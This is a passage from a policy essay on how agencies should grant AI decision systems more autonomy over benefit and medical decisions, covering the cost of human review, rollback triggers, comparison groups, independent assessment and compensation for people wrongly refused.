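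A scholar discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) examined the main arguments for a right to a human decision and concluded that attempts to derive it from first principles "do not succeed". Solove and Matsumi note that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. If so, adding a human reviewer doesn't answer their moral objection, and a person would have to make the decision from the start.

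### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the system with. If it doesn't renew a prescription, a Utah patient without a regular doctor may have to go without the drug, while a patient with a good doctor may have a visit that also catches diabetes. The system could help the first patient and harm the second, so a state could reasonably give it more autonomy for patients without regular doctors than for everyone else.

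People also disagree about who should bear the risk. The Tony Blair Institute argues that delay harms poor and underserved people most. But those people are often the least able to report a wrong decision, so they bear much of the risk whether the agency moves quickly or slowly. The agency and the company selling the system bear much less, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

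The remaining question is whether anyone can put an upper limit on unseen harm. If experts can find the errors in a random sample of files, people who favor caution and people who favor speed disagree mostly about numbers, and a record can settle the disagreement. If the harm doesn't show up in the files, as with the check-ups that Utah's licensing board feared patients would miss, the state has to compare people's later health, preferably in a trial. If nobody can say what the right decision was, neither the record nor the health comparison is enough.

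### What is a review worth?

Suppose a caseworker's review takes ten minutes and costs the agency $7.50. It is worth keeping if that is less than

*p* × *d* × *L*,

where *p* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that caseworkers catch, and *L* the loss from an uncaught error.

If caseworkers catch 60% of wrongful refusals and each one costs the claimant $5,000, review is worth $3 a claim at an error rate of 0.1% and $36 at 1.2%. The agency should drop review at the lower rate and keep it at the higher one. It can't tell which rate it faces from 250 cases without an error, because that record rules out only rates above about 1.2%.

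The break-even error rate here is 0.25%, because 0.0025 × 0.6 × $5,000 equals the $7.50 cost of a review. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the agency needs about 1,200 cases with no errors. That number is roughly 3*dL* divided by the cost of a review, so if the loss were $50,000 instead of $5,000, the agency would need about 12,000.

Reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. If they do so in 0.1% of the cases that the system gets right, and these mistakes also cost $5,000 each, the added loss is about $5 a claim, which is more than the $3 that review saves at the lower error rate. Emanuel's argument about human review is sound in principle, but with these numbers it applies only if the system's error rate is below about 0.17%. An agency can't know whether it is without measuring both kinds of mistake.

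If reversing a refusal a week later still saves Joan $3,000 of the $5,000, catching the error before the letter goes out saves her only $2,000 more. Prior approval is then worth an average of $1.20 more per claim than after-the-fact review at the lower error rate, and $14.40 more at the higher one. The agency has to weigh that benefit against making every claimant wait for a caseworker.

Whoever saves money by dropping review often doesn't bear the losses. With 10,000 claims a month, dropping review saves the agency $75,000. At an error rate of 1.2%, 72 more people each lose $5,000, or $360,000 in total, and none of that appears in the agency's budget. At 0.1%, the added loss is only $30,000, less than the agency saves, but six more people still lose $5,000 each so that the agency can save money. An agency that sets *L* itself also has a reason to set it low.

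### What each step should require

Angelidis and colleagues give every stage a measure and a test but let the emergency service that uses the agent set the pass marks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is another detailed proposal, still in draft, and its lead author used to head the US regulator of national banks. Under this proposal, a bank states how much an AI agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls surround it. Each part of that claim comes with tests it could fail.

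Table cells that name a source adapt that source's proposal. The other cells combine the evidence on shadow mode, human review and rare errors.

| Step | Claim to be shown | Evidence | Comparator | What blocks the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into shadow mode | The system gives stable answers and declines cases it cannot decide | Angelidis and colleagues propose repeated runs, unanswerable cases and a replay of archived cases | Angelidis and colleagues use what analysts delivered at the time | Staff could see the outputs, or an output could affect a real case |
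| Into prior approval | The system makes no more serious errors than staff, overall and in high-risk groups | Adjudicated disagreements and a random sample of agreed cases | Staff deciding the same live cases | Angelidis and colleagues require results that hold across types of event |
| Into after-the-fact review | The system is safe enough without its reviewers, and staff can undo its errors in time | Confirmed overrides, adjusted for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | The same process with prior approval | Hsu and colleagues treat reflexive approval as a failed claim of human control |
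| Into sampled audit | Checking every case costs more than the harm it prevents | Enough adjudicated cases for the cost rule, with extra checks on refusals | A random group that staff decide without the system | An audit would miss the main harms, or nobody could trace the people affected |
| Into wider scope | The earlier results also hold for the new cases | A new shadow phase on those cases | Staff deciding the new cases | Hsu and colleagues normally void the old claim when the domain expands |

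The step into after-the-fact review needs the most care, because it is the first at which errors take effect before anyone checks them. A low rejection rate isn't enough to justify this step, since staff may have stopped checking the outputs, but Angelidis and colleagues would let an agent leave supervision after a period in which staff reject few of them.

Hsu and colleagues deal with this better. They would track how long reviewers take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and would periodically plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the approvals are reflexive, they classify the agent at the next level of autonomy, whatever its official settings. On this view, an agency whose caseworkers approve everything within seconds has already given its agent more autonomy without deciding to.

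The same agency can also keep different decisions at different stages of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues sort actions largely by how easily someone can reverse them, and note that an agent that reads records on its own may be less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. Joan's agency could let the system approve claims while caseworkers still check every refusal, much as Medicare's WISeR model does.

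### What should trigger a step back?

Few health institutions can specify a performance threshold at which they would reassess a system, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*. Without such a threshold, managers who have staked their reputations on a launch can explain away each bad result.

Some triggers don't require evidence of harm. Hsu and colleagues would normally withdraw a claim of reliability when the agent becomes able to take a more consequential kind of action, loses an important control, or receives a model update that could change its behaviour. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI coding agents, automatically lowers an agent's autonomy if a repeated test or live results take a measure past its threshold.

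Other triggers depend on an audit, and the agency must balance missing problems against raising false alarms. Suppose it audits 500 random decisions a month and tolerates wrongful refusals in 1% of decisions, so it expects to find about five. It could restore prior approval whenever it finds ten or more. If the true rate were still 1%, that would happen by chance in about 3% of months. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, the audit would have only about a 54% chance of catching it each month, and each month of delay would mean 100 more wrongful refusals.

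A threshold of eight raises the chance of catching the doubling in the first month to about 78%, but it produces false alarms in about 13% of months. The lower threshold is probably better here, because reviewing all 3,050 of a month's refusals costs about $23,000, while 100 extra wrongful refusals cost claimants $500,000, and the caseworkers would prevent about 60% of that loss.

If the system makes an especially serious error, such as wrongly stopping payments to someone who needs them for medical care, the agency should stop automatic refusals of that kind without waiting for a statistical test, and keep them off until it has found the cause. The agency should also respond if the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch falls sharply, for example by giving them fewer cases per day.

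Hsu and colleagues also suggest that permission could lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it based on fresh evidence. This suits hidden errors particularly well because the agency has to check even when everything seems fine, whereas an ordinary trigger works only if somebody notices a problem.

Reducing the system's autonomy also requires people to take over the work. At ten minutes each, reviewing 3,050 refusals takes about 510 hours a month, or three to four full-time caseworkers. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would take about 11 caseworkers. If the agency has dismissed them, it can't carry out its plan. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy group, would require plans for continuing patients' care when an AI service shuts down. A benefits agency needs a similar plan for continuing to pay claimants.

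### A group that people still decide

The agency could permanently reserve a random 5% of claims, 500 a month, for caseworkers who never see the system's output. Amsterdam lost its comparison group when its model replaced the old screening. Such a group also keeps caseworkers in practice and helps the agency distinguish a faulty system from a change in the world. If refusals rise equally in both groups after a factory closes, the system probably isn't the cause.

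Such a group is less useful for counting rare errors. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 0.7% of claimants and the system wrongly refuses 1.4%, the agency needs about 3,300 adjudicated claims from each group to detect the difference reliably, which would take about seven months. The group is more useful for outcomes that other organizations already record, such as evictions or hospital admissions, because the agency can compare everyone in both groups without paying experts to reread files.

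The comparison gives some people a worse decision, and Lobel would presumably object to that if the system were clearly better. The agency can reduce the harm by recording the caseworker's decision, running the system in the background, and sending any case where the two disagree to an expert before the letter goes out. This still allows a fair comparison of error rates, though it makes later outcomes less informative because the expert has corrected some of the decisions.

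A permanent group isn't always necessary. Withholding a clearly better insulin pump, for example, would be hard to justify because its errors show quickly. The case for a permanent group is much stronger when harm takes years to appear or when developers keep changing the system, since earlier results may not hold for a new version.

### Who should judge the evidence?

Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. At the lowest, an institution compiles its own documents and settings without any testing. At the middle level, it tests its own agent, and at the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the report. They argue that the level should rise with the stakes and that a low-risk tool may need only the lowest.

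For a system that can refuse benefits without a caseworker, only the highest level seems adequate. Even then, an assessor who runs a standard set of tests will miss the errors those tests don't cover. The scheme also covers operational reliability but not fairness, so an agent could pass while refusing valid claims far more often when the claimant speaks little English.

The assessor should therefore draw the random sample, choose some of the planted errors and have access to claimants as well as their files. An assessor the vendor selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the evaluation also helps, because outsiders can then check the method. Stanford Law School noted in March that Doctronic had no plans to publish its own evaluation.

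Some doctors want regulators to license AI much as they license clinicians. Emanuel supports this too, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, so his case for autonomy does not mean leaving the decision to vendors. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes one version of licensing, with national examinations, a supervised "residency" at accredited centres and a defined scope of practice.

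The comparison with doctors is useful but incomplete. A faulty model can make the same mistake in every clinic on the same day, so it can harm more patients than one bad doctor. A developer can also replace a model overnight with one that hasn't passed the same examination, so an AI licence would have to cover a particular version and lapse after significant changes.

The Cicero Institute's bill combines a two-year provisional licence with a 90-day deadline for deciding complete applications. The deadline addresses the worry about delay. The provisional period could provide the missing evidence, but only if someone independent collects it during those two years.

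An assessor can estimate an error rate but can't decide alone how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, because that depends on whose losses matter and how much. Claimants and patients should help set that limit before anyone sees the results, and the assessor should have the power to stop any increase in autonomy that exceeds it.

### Remedies for people already harmed

Reducing the system's autonomy protects future claimants but does nothing for those it has already refused. When Joan's agency discovers that the system misreads lump sums, it should find and reopen every past case in which the claimant had an unusually large payment. It can do this only if it has kept the data the system used and a record of which version decided each claim. Hsu and colleagues' scheme would record the model, its tools and its settings for every deployment.

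The agency should pay what it owes without asking people to apply, since many still don't know anything went wrong. It should also stop collecting any debts the system created until someone has checked them. Back payments alone won't restore a lost flat or a damaged credit record, so the agency also needs a way to compensate people for these consequences.

Compensation after a scandal tends to be slow and can be small. Michigan's US$20 million settlement, divided evenly among the roughly 44,000 wrong fraud findings, would come to about $450 each. An agency could instead set money aside for compensation when it increases autonomy. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay each of the six people $5,000 and still keep $45,000 of the $75,000 it saves each month.

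The fund can compensate people who were harmed only if they are found. If an error follows a pattern, such as affecting cases with lump sums, one discovered case can lead to the others. If it doesn't, a 5% audit will find only about one in 20 of the people harmed, and the rest will get nothing. That is a good reason to keep reviewing refusals for longer than the cost rule alone would suggest.
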